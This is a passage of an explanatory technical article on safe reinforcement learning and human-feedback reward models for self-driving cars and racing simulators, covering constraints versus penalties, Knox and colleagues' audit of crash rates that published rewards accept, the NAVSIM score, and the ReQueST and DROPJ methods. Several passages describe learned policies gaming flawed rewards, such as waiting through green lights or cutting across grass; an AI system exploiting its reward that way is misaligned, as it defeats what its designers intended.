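# Learning from human feedback in self-driving cars and racing simulators: speed against safety limits

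## How a learned driver is told to be fast and to be safe

A learned driving policy is a program that drives a car, in a simulator or on a road, using rules it learned in training rather than rules engineers wrote. Its developers want it to make progress, which means a short lap time on a race track and no needless waiting in traffic. They also want it to stay on the road, hit nothing and obey the law. Good driving is hard to write down as a formula, so many developers also use learning from human feedback, in which they collect people's judgements of how a car drove and turn them into a training signal.

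Speed and safety conflict most clearly in a bend. The fastest path, the racing line, uses the full width of the track: the car enters at the outside edge, touches the inside edge near the middle of the turn and runs back out to the outside. This wider arc allows a higher speed, but a small steering error at either edge puts the car on the grass. The centre line is slower but leaves room for such an error. Many teams in the driverless class of Formula Student UK, a student engineering competition, take the centre line. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) puts the resulting loss at about 9.8% of lap time, or two seconds on the circuit in question. Faster series allow less caution. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) describes racing in which overly conservative driving is a disadvantage and a slight error in perception or control can end in a crash.

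### Policy, reward and cost

The car's state at each moment includes its position, its speed and what the cameras show. The policy maps that state to an action, which is a setting of steering, throttle and brake. The action leads to a new state, and the resulting chain of states and actions is a trajectory. A short piece of a trajectory, say two seconds, is a segment.

A reward function assigns a number to each moment of driving. A simple reward for racing is the distance covered along the track since the last moment. Reinforcement learning improves the driving policy by trial and error. The policy drives, a program adds up the rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher totals more likely. Researchers formalise this setting as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each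 possible next state, and the reward function. They often add a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy trained on a reward for distance alone will drive over the grass wherever that is quicker, so developers add a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events such as collisions or seconds spent off the track. R(π) is the total reward that a policy π earns on average, and C(π) is its average total cost. Both averages cover everything that varies between drives, such as the starting position, the grip of the tyres and any randomness in the policy. The two standard ways to combine R and C produce policies that drive differently.

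### A price or a limit

The penalty form subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed rate λ:

maximise R(π) − λ · C(π)

The constraint form leaves the reward alone and caps the cost at a limit d:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A Markov decision process with such a cost and limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and treats it as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning.

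In a simple example, a track has one corner that the car can cut. Cutting it saves 1 second a lap and puts the car off the track for 1 second. The reward is the number of seconds saved compared with a clean lap, and the cost is the number of seconds spent off the track.

| Laps on which the car cuts the corner | Reward per lap | Cost per lap | Penalised score, λ = 0.5 | Penalised score, λ = 1 | Penalised score, λ = 2 |
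|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The best policy cuts the corner on every lap when λ is below 1 and never cuts it when λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, all three policies score the same.

Under the constraint form, a limit of d = 0 rules out cutting the corner. A limit of d = 0.5 allows it on half the laps, and the best policy cuts the corner that often. At d = 1 or above, the car cuts the corner on every lap. A policy trained for speed will generally use whatever allowance a limit above zero gives it.

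Now suppose the track changes and the same cut saves 5 seconds. The penalty of λ = 2 no longer keeps the car on the track, because 5 − 2 is more than zero. The limit of d = 0 still does. A large enough gain in speed can outweigh a penalty, but not a constraint. Formula Student has both in its rules. According to *(hu)Man vs. Machine*, a car that knocks over a cone receives a time penalty, while a car that leaves the track completely has its run voided. Game scores tend to use only penalties. In the version of the Car Racing video game that *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) uses for evaluation, a new patch of track earns 10 points and veering onto the grass loses 1.

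For some problems, no λ matches a given limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example. The task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit ε that lies between 0 and 1. The right answer is x = arcsin(ε), where sin(x) just reaches the limit. If a penalty c · sin(x) replaces the limit, no value of c leads to that answer. With c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. With c above 1, it is at 0, which stays further below the limit than necessary and sacrifices performance. At c = 1 these two extremes tie. In the corner example, the half-and-half policy at least ties for best at λ = 1, whereas here the right answer is not even tied for best at any value of c.

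Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible in a place between them. A policy that picks randomly among the available moves does this perfectly, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards guarantees that training will find it.

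### Letting the price adjust itself

Most algorithms for constrained problems still use a penalty internally, but they change its weight λ during training. Kushwaha and colleagues give the usual rule, which is to add α · (C(π) − d) to λ after each round, where α is a step size, and never let λ fall below zero. This raises λ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy stays under.

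The corner example shows both the appeal of this rule and a weakness. With the limit at d = 0.5, the step size at α = 0.6 and λ starting at 0, the best policy cuts the corner on every lap. Its cost is 1, so λ rises by 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. The same happens in the next three rounds, with λ at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. When λ reaches 1.2, the penalty for cutting the corner outweighs the gain, so the best policy stays on the track. Its cost is 0, and λ falls back to 0.9. From then on, λ alternates between 0.9 and 1.2. Averaged over many rounds, the car is off the track for half a second per lap, as the limit allows. But a developer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets one that either always cuts the corner or never does.

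Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this problem is general and doesn't depend on the choice of step sizes. Adjusting the penalty weight λ produces a sequence of policies that meets the limit as a whole, but it may not settle on a single policy that does. To fix this, they give the policy the current λ as an additional input and keep updating λ after training, while the system is in use. In the corner example, a limit of zero avoids the swing, because any λ above 1 gives the clean policy and nothing then lowers λ.

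One argument for constraints is accountability, since an outsider can check a limit of half a second per lap. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a λ of 0.7 has meaning only alongside a particular reward function, and that lowering it to 0.6 can pass for routine tuning even though it relaxes the safety requirement. They accept that a penalty is better for a soft preference, such as a slightly smoother ride. They also accept that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model that meets its limit on the training data may break it on new data. Penalties share this last weakness, so it isn't a reason to prefer them.

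### Why an average limit does not protect a single lap

C(π) is an average, so very different kinds of driving can have the same value. A policy can meet a limit of 0.5 seconds by spending half a second on the grass every lap. It can also meet it with a full second on every other lap, or with 99 clean laps and then a crash that leaves the car off the track for 50 seconds. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their method limits the expected total, so any particular trajectory may exceed the limit. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that a policy with a violation in every trajectory still satisfies this kind of limit if the violations are small enough.

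Damage can vary widely between episodes even when the average exactly meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the episode. If the limit on average damage is 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. One episode in six then ends with no damage. About a third end with more than 5 units, since the chance of six lefts in a row is (5/6)⁶, or about 0.33.

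Stricter limits exist. A developer can require the total cost to stay under the limit in every episode with probability 1, a form that *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out. In the corner example, with a limit of 0.5, this forbids the full cut on any lap. Kushwaha and colleagues describe several others:

- A limit on every moment, for example a minimum distance to the car ahead that must hold at all times. Developers often enforce it with a separate safety filter that overrides the policy's action.
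- A limit on the probability of failure, such as at most one crash in a given number of trips.
- A limit on the average cost of the worst cases, known as conditional value at risk. Over the worst tenth of laps, the policy that cuts every other lap averages 1 second off the track, and the policy that crashes once in a hundred laps averages 5. This limit separates two drivers that the plain average treats as equal.

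In theory, limiting the average cost to zero also limits the cost to zero on practically every lap, because cost is never negative. In practice nobody can observe the true average, and a policy that leaves the track on 1% of its laps still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test laps without a fault. Many algorithms also meet the limit only at the end of training and may break it along the way, according to Vignola and colleagues, who designed theirs to respect it in every training episode. Breaking the limit during training hardly matters in a simulator, but on a real track it means a real car leaves the track.

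### Turning people's answers into a reward function

Everything so far assumes that somebody has written the reward and the cost. Seconds off the track are easy to count, but it is much harder to decide in advance how many points to deduct for late braking, jerky steering or a close pass. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that learns the reward from people's comparisons instead. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The method discards pairs that can't be compared and fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to the remaining answers.

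The fit needs a link between rewards and answers, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each item in a comparison a hidden strength, and the chance that one item wins is its share of the two strengths combined. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the common rewriting in which the strength is the exponential of a score. For driving, the score of a segment is the sum of the predicted rewards over its moments. If segment A has the score S(A) and segment B the score S(B), then

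P(A preferred to B) = exp(S(A)) / [exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B))]

Only the difference between the scores matters, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed answers as probable as possible. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. Let μ be 1 if the person preferred A, 0 if the person preferred B, and 0.5 for a tie. For one comparison,

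loss = −[μ · ln P(A preferred to B) + (1 − μ) · ln P(B preferred to A)]

Suppose the car stays on the track in segment A, with predicted rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 at three moments, and cuts the corner in segment B, with predicted rewards of 0.9, −0.6 and 0.7. Each segment's score is the sum of its rewards, which is 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a push 2.7 times as strong. A tie gives a loss of 0.81 and also narrows the gap, because equal scores would fit a tie best.

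People sometimes choose the worse clip by mistake, even when the better one is obvious. If the reward model's scores for the two clips differ by 10, one such mistake would produce a loss of about 10 and distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random. This keeps the predicted probability of either answer at 5% or more, so a mistake produces a loss of no more than about 3. They also keep collecting comparisons while the policy trains, because otherwise the policy can learn to drive in ways that the reward model overrates and that no person has yet seen.

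Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, observe that most later work keeps this framework, including its central assumption that people tend to prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward. Because each comparison yields one answer and the fitted reward is one number, the reward includes whatever trade-off the raters made between speed and risk. If they favour the faster clip when the gain is large and the car is only briefly on the grass, the reward model contains a penalty with an unstated λ. Comparisons also don't establish an absolute level of reward or safety. Adding the same amount to the reward at every moment doesn't change the model's predictions for clips of equal length, and a person who prefers A to B may consider both dangerous. A constraint needs a separate cost and a limit, although the cost can also come from people's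 judgements.

People can give several kinds of feedback on driving besides comparisons. A safety label is a person's judgment of whether a segment or action is safe, regardless of speed. In a takeover, a supervising driver takes control from the policy, which suggests that the policy may have made a mistake just before. A score is a person's rating of a single trajectory on a fixed scale. A passenger can also choose a setting, such as a "relaxed" or "sporty" mode, to indicate how the car should drive from then on.

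### Testing a plan and testing a drive

Developers test the resulting policy in one of two ways. In an open-loop test, the policy receives recordings of a human drive and plans a path at each moment, but doesn't control the car. A program compares each plan with a reference, usually the path the human took. A common measure is the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the two paths. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the car and so affect what it observes next. This requires a real car or a simulator. Engineers can build the simulator by hand or train it on recorded driving, and a simulator trained this way is called a world model.

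Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. For example, a policy might drift outwards by 10 centimetres a second in a long bend. In an open-loop test with one-second plans, every plan starts from the human driver's position and ends 10 centimetres from the human path, which is an excellent result. In a closed-loop test the errors add up, and after ten seconds the car is a metre wide of its line and probably on the grass. It may end up even further off, because a policy that learned by copying human drivers has seen few examples from that position, and its errors compound once it leaves the states those drivers visited, as *LaWanle* (2026) notes.

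*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Open-loop measures penalize sound alternatives to what the human driver did, such as waiting behind a cyclist whom the human overtook. Other road users in a recording also do not react to the plan. Closed-loop results depend on the simulator's physics and on the controller that turns a planned path into steering. Some benchmarks, such as NAVSIM, fall between the two. NAVSIM uses real driving logs and simulates the consequences of each plan, but keeps the surrounding traffic on its recorded course. Its second version adds starting points near the human path, with views rendered in advance. According to *LaWanle*, this means the policy still never faces a view that its own plan produced.

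Measuring a policy's cost against a limit requires a closed-loop test, because the cost C(π) is an average over the trajectories that the policy itself produces. An open-loop test produces no such trajectories, so it cannot count how many seconds the car spends off the track. It can still give an indication of the cost by checking whether a planned path overlaps the grass or a recorded car.

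## What crash rates hand-written driving rewards accept

Engineers who write a driving reward by hand usually include a penalty for crashes, but the formula rarely makes clear at what crash rate progress offsets the penalties. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated this rate for a group of published reward functions. By their estimate, none required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

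The audit covers 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They include every such paper the team had found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue when the survey began, and some from respected venues devoted to automated driving. The team arbitrarily chose ten for close study. Only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive, so the team got the missing details for the other nine from their authors.

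The team applied eight checks. Four can reveal definite flaws: rewards for driving habits rather than outcomes, a ranking of drives that people would reject, too much tolerance for risk, and loopholes that a policy can learn to exploit. The other four reveal only grounds for suspicion: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions.

### Crashing, parking and arriving

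The ranking check compares a drive in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it stays parked, and one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway. Knox and colleagues presume that people would rank them in that order, from best to worst, and add up each drive's rewards to see whether the totals give the same ranking.

This calculation was possible for nine of the ten reward functions; in the tenth paper's task, collisions appear to be impossible. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total reward than staying parked. The table shows three of those seven, all written for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, followed by the two functions that ranked the drives correctly.

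| Reward function written for | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| A roundabout in CARLA (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving in CARLA (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Intersections with blocked views (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through crowds, LeTS-Drive (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

In the first row, for example, the car earns 1 point for every metre it drives, so half of a 1 km route earns it 500 points, and gaining speed adds 3. The reward penalises a crash only once, by about 2 points, nearly all of them for leaving the lane, because the weight on collision damage is only 0.00002.

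One of the seven failures comes from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-road standards. Without it, six of the remaining eight functions fail.

### The indifference test

A reward function can rank arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing, and still accept far too many crashes. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives an example in which a crash scores −50, staying parked 0 and arriving 10. A policy that arrives on 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so this reward function ranks it above staying parked.

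The indifference test finds the point at which driving and staying parked score the same. Let G be the total reward of a drive, and let p be the probability that the car arrives rather than crashes. The reward function is indifferent when

G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(crash)]

and dividing p by 1 − p gives the number of successful trips per crash:

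p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(parked)]

The top of this fraction is what a crash loses compared with staying parked, and the bottom is what a successful trip gains. Each successful trip covers the whole route and the crashing trip covers half of it, so

kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a 1 km route on which a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and arriving 10. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and parking have the same expected score when −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p). This gives p = 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. Per crash, the car then drives a third of a kilometre on successful trips and half a kilometre on the crashed trip, or about 0.83 km in total. Driving has a higher expected score than parking if the car averages more than that distance per crash.

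For the intersection function in the table, a crash loses 9.1 points compared with parking and a success gains 1.8. About five successes therefore offset one crash, which works out to 0.11 km per crash on a 20-metre route. For LeTS-Drive, p is 0.9617, which gives 1.02 km per crash on a 40-metre route. The audit's appendix prints a crash total of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, which would give only 0.2 km per crash, but that total is the reward formula's value for a collision at zero speed. At the average speed the audit assumes, the formula gives about −2,342, which fits the stated p.

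The seven functions that prefer a crash to parking have no such threshold. They favour setting off even if a crash halfway is certain.

For comparison, the audit uses US crash rates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). In 2014 and 2015, drivers aged 16 and 17 were in 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 112,000 km. Drivers aged 50 to 59 had one per 511,000 km. Knox and colleagues call this the safest group, although drivers in their sixties crashed less often, at one per 668,000 km. For drunk teenagers, the audit assumes 37 times the usual teenage risk, or about one crash per 3,000 km.

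Even LeTS-Drive's reward function would therefore accept a policy that crashes thousands of times as often as a drunk teenager. Knox and colleagues say 2,000 times, while the figures above give nearly 3,000. The comparison is rough because police reports omit many minor bumps while the simulator penalises every collision, but this difference could hardly explain such a large gap.

For the intersection function to require driving as safe as a sober 16-year-old's, the crash penalty would have to be about 10 million points instead of 10. A learning algorithm that starts with a clumsy policy would then probably learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, and suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

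### Shaping and tuning

Designers also make learning easier through reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour that they expect to lead to good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 papers use it. The policy may pursue these added rewards even when doing so makes its driving worse. In the racing game, the reward for staying near the middle of the track kept the car off the faster racing line, a drawback acknowledged in that paper. On a road, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

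In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) describe a widely used reward for CARLA that rewards the car for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Some policies learned to wait through the short green phase because they could easily earn more reward by standing still at the next red light.

Some forms of shaping leave the best policy unchanged under certain assumptions. Potential-based shaping gives each state a score and rewards only changes in that score, so a car that drives in a circle gains nothing overall. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping from the true reward. Knox and colleagues advise designers to write a reward for outcomes first, add any shaping separately, and report both totals.

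Trial and error is the other common cause. A designer trains a policy, watches it drive, adjusts the reward weights and tries again. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues about their process worked this way. The resulting reward may suit one algorithm and one set of test roads but fail elsewhere.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues had 30 reinforcement learning experts write reward functions for a small grid world, where an agent should eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They found that 68% of the experts wrote reward functions overfitted to their choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote functions whose best policy didn't do the intended task. The experts tended to judge each action on its own, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. In driving, the same mismatch lets many small rewards for progress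 outweigh the penalty for a crash.

Knox and colleagues see two legitimate uses for trial and error: tuning a separate shaping reward, and correcting the true reward when a policy's behaviour shows that the designer misunderstood which outcomes matter.

### From the reward to the trained policy

The audit measures the crash rate a reward function would accept, not how often a trained car crashes. In all nine functions, arriving scores higher than crashing halfway, so the reward favors avoiding the crash if the policy can complete the route. In the 2017 CARLA function, a collision directly subtracts only about 2 points, but it also ends the drive, so the car misses the 500 points left on the route.

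A low crash penalty does more harm when there is no quick and safe way forward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that faces a stationary obstacle. A human would wait, but if the reward function penalizes every moment of delay, the total delay penalty can eventually exceed the crash penalty, so that hitting the obstacle scores higher than waiting.

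*CaRL* shows that a policy can do relatively well with a reward that fails the audit. Its reward is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a multiplier for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive and subtracts 1 more point. A crash halfway therefore earns about 49 points and staying parked earns 0, so the reward fails the ranking check. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the extra penalty small so that, early in training, the policy isn't punished for starting to drive. On a CARLA benchmark that lowers scores for infractions, their policy scored 64, against 22 and 7 for two earlier learned planners. A rule-based planner with extra information about the test scenarios scored 73. These scores don't show that the policy is safe enough for a road.

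The audit's numbers also depend on its assumptions. Knox and colleagues had to estimate several route lengths, and they assumed a parked LeTS-Drive car would lose points for 120 seconds. At 60 seconds, the threshold would rise from 1.02 to about 3.2 km per crash, which is still very low. The audit also leaves out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for only 37% of its value, so training optimized a somewhat different total from the one in the audit.

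### Multiplying instead of subtracting

The PDM score of the NAVSIM benchmark handles crashes differently. Its name comes from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner. The policy plans four seconds of driving from a recorded scene, and *NAVSIM* (2024) defines the score of the plan as

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · C) / 12

Each part lies between 0 and 1:

- NC stands for "no collisions". It is 0 if the car hits a road user and is at fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
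- DAC, drivable area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), a single corner of the car outside the area is enough for a zero.
- EP, ego progress, is the distance covered along the route as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely cover.
- TTC, time to collision, drops from 1 to 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision, assuming that it keeps its speed and heading.
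- C, comfort, depends on limits on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, progress in a scene cannot make up for hitting a pedestrian or driving off the road. A high score on one term inside the brackets can still offset a low score on another, as *Driving on Registers* (2026) points out. A car that makes full progress with a dangerously small margin scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 7/12. A car that starts at rest and stays there can also score 7/12, because it gets full marks for margin and comfort.

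The PDM score passes the ranking check, with 0 for a crash, 7/12 for staying parked and 1 for a perfect drive. It does much worse on the indifference test because NAVSIM averages the score over many scenes. The multiplication works like a constraint within a scene, but averaging turns it back into a penalty that higher scores in other scenes can offset. Here p = 7/12 means that seven perfect scenes and five crashes average the same as twelve scenes spent parked. Smaller gains in progress can also offset crashes. A policy that makes 90% of the possible progress in every scene, with full marks otherwise, scores 23/24, the same as a policy that makes full progress but crashes in one scene out of 24.

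*NAVSIM* acknowledges other gaps in the score, which ignores traffic lights and stop signs and doesn't penalize the car when another vehicle hits it from behind. The benchmark's second version adds multipliers for driving in the wrong direction and running a red light. It also cancels many penalties when the human driver in the recording committed the same violation, according to *Vault* (2026). Some developers now train policies on the PDM score and test them with it, so these remaining trade-offs can affect how a car learns to drive.

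### Reward functions from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have repeated the audit for reward functions published in 2025 and 2026, but some papers give enough detail for a rough calculation. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), reaching a goal earns 1 point. A collision at 10 metres per second subtracts between 1 and 4 points, depending on a coefficient that varies at random between simulated cars. If we count each goal as one trip and ignore the smaller terms, a car can crash once for every one to four successful trips without its total reward falling below zero.

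*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives 0.25 points per waypoint and subtracts at most 2 points for a collision at the same speed, so eight waypoints offset even the largest penalty. This leniency is partly deliberate, because the reward coefficients are randomized to fill the simulated traffic with different kinds of drivers. The policy receives its coefficients as inputs, so an audit would have to test the specific coefficients a developer chooses to use.

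Other recent work tries to correct the flaws the audit found. Abouelazm and colleagues don't penalise running out of time, and they add a penalty for getting too close to other vehicles, which applies before any collision. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, their reward cut collision rates by an average of 21% compared with earlier designs. They still set the weight on crashes by trial and error. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) criticises adding all the objectives into one number and ranks them by priority instead.

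Reward models fitted to people's judgements need the same checks. Knox and colleagues note that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward function without already knowing the right one, and suggest their tests as a partial substitute. Before training a policy on a reward model, a developer could have it score a crash, a parked car and a successful trip, then calculate from those scores the crash rate it accepts.

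## Car Racing: human preferences with safety reasons attached

Car Racing is a simple video game in which a car, seen from above, follows a track that changes with every drive. Two related methods, ReQueST (2019) and DROPJ (2026), use it to test whether a car can learn to avoid the grass from people's judgements of imagined drives. A world model generates these drives, so people can judge leaving the track as bad without the car actually having to do it.

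The game's official description, Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, lists steering, throttle and brake as the controls. The driving program receives a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels. The standard score divides 1,000 points among the patches of track and deducts 0.1 points per frame, so a car that finishes in 732 frames scores 926.8. Driving on grass has no penalty beyond lost time unless the car leaves the playing area, which deducts 100 points and ends the drive. ReQueST and DROPJ use the score mentioned earlier, under which the 10 points for one new patch offset the penalty for ten steps on the grass or kerb.

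### Labelling drives that never took place

ReQueST is short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, began by recording drives with random actions and training a world model on them. A program then composes hypothetical drives. It starts from a real frame of the game, uses the world model to predict where 50 steps of steering, throttle and brake would lead, and adjusts those actions until the predicted drive does as well as possible on one of four criteria:

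- Uncertainty: four copies of the reward model disagree about the drive as much as possible. In Car Racing, these drives show the car going to the edge of the road and slowing down.
- High predicted reward: if the user finds fault with such a drive, the reward model contains a loophole that a policy could exploit.
- Low predicted reward: these drives show the car leaving the road as quickly as it can, which ordinary driving rarely does.
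- Novelty: the drive differs from those the user has already labelled. In practice the car often stood still, because most of the earlier drives showed it moving.

The user labels each step as good (a new patch of road), unsafe (off the road) or neutral (road the car has already covered). The reward model estimates the probability of each label and predicts a reward of 10 × P(good) − P(unsafe). For example, a step that is good with probability 0.7 and unsafe with probability 0.2 has a predicted reward of 6.8. The program then retrains the reward model and composes new drives until the user is satisfied with what the model has learned.

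A program simulated the users in these experiments by labelling drives according to the true reward. In Car Racing, ReQueST scored higher than two baselines that used labels on drives in the game itself. The baselines' drives were less varied and seldom showed the car off the road. When Reddy and colleagues removed the criteria one at a time, the Car Racing score fell most without the criterion of low predicted reward. They measured only the score there, so the result doesn't show how often the car drove on the grass. They measured safety in a simpler task, where a dot has to reach a goal without entering a trap. ReQueST's agent never entered the trap, while the baselines failed 75% of the time.

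In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with paid contractors instead of simulated users. The task was to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off its edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model, and labelling took another 10 hours. Contractors labelled each clip by drawing a curve showing how good each moment was, rather than choosing among three labels.

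Training the resulting agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of its falls were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The agent collected two of the three apples on average. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning collected all three, but only after more than 900 falls.

### A person drives inside the simulator

Kazantzidis and colleagues published DROPJ (Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and Justifications) in July 2026 to address two weaknesses they saw in ReQueST. Users wait minutes while ReQueST composes each drive, and the method has no way to put safety ahead of progress once the car drives itself. In DROPJ's name, the "dream world" is the world model, and a justification is the reason a person gives for a preference. *How to train your agent*, an earlier paper by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues,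 had already combined preferences with reasons. In that method, people judged single actions while the agent was training.

The first step is to build the world model. An encoder compresses each image into 32 numbers. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the drive so far, predicts the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the car's action, and a decoder turns the prediction back into an image. The training data were 600 drives of 1,000 steps each, recorded by playing the game. Most of this driving was safe, but it included some deliberate errors to stand in for past failures. Kazantzidis and colleagues call these drives "real-world" to distinguish them from drives inside the world model, although they were recorded in the game.

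The deliberate errors matter because a world model predicts poorly where it has little data. *DreamerAD* (2026) notes that world models for road driving, when trained on near-expert drives, hallucinate if a planned path strays far from what the human drivers did. That is a problem for a method that needs pictures of bad driving. But the problem may depend on the task. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every unsafe recording from their data, the resulting agent was about as safe as before.

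In the second step, a person drives inside the world model with the arrow keys, sometimes steering onto the grass on purpose. Ten drives of about 30 seconds were enough. ReQueST's program took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to generate a single 50-step drive, and its best model required 75 drives, or about four hours of waiting. The human drives were also more varied, scoring 25.6 on a diversity measure compared with 14.4 for ReQueST's.

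### Two safety questions and a preference

The third step turns these drives into a reward model. A program cuts out pairs of clips at random, each 20 steps long, which is roughly 0.6 seconds of play. The person says whether clip A is safe and whether clip B is safe. Only if both are safe does the program ask which is better. The answers determine the label μ in the loss function from the first section:

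| Is A safe? | Is B safe? | Which is better? | Label μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | not asked | 1 |
| No | Yes | not asked | 0 |
| No | No | not asked | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | A | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | B | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | Equal | 0.5 |

Two weights produce these values. The safety weight, here 1, applies when exactly one clip is unsafe. The default weight, here 0.75, applies when both clips are safe and one is better for another reason, such as covering more distance. The label is the weight itself if the person favours A, and 1 minus the weight if they favour B.

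Suppose that in one pair of clips, the car cuts across the grass and covers a lot of track in clip A, but takes the same bend slowly on the road in clip B. The person answers "no" for A and "yes" for B, so the label is 1 − 1 = 0. In another pair, the car stays on the road in both clips, but barely moves in A and takes a bend cleanly in B. The person answers "yes" for both and then chooses "B", so the label is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

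The two labels affect the reward model differently. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the label. For the second pair, that happens when B's score exceeds A's by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, and a wider gap raises the loss. For the first pair, the loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the scores move apart.

Without the safety questions, the person would still choose B in both pairs, and both labels would be 0. DROPJ's safety questions keep the label at 0 for the answer about the grass but raise it above 0 for the answer about speed, which makes that preference for B weaker.

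Two unsafe clips get a label of 0.5, even if one car touches the grass with one wheel for an instant and the other drives across a field. The pair therefore gives the reward model no information about severity. Under the annotation rules, the person also skips any pair in which one car is leaving the road and the other is returning to it, so the direct comparisons contain little about how to recover from a mistake.

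### Planning with the learned reward

DROPJ chooses actions with a planning procedure called model predictive control instead of training a separate policy network. Each time it plans, a program generates 15 short sequences of actions, such as driving straight, braking, or turning left for ten steps and then going straight for five. The world model predicts the result of each sequence over 15 steps, or about half a second, and the reward model adds up the predicted rewards. The car carries out the first four actions of the sequence with the highest total, and then the program plans again.

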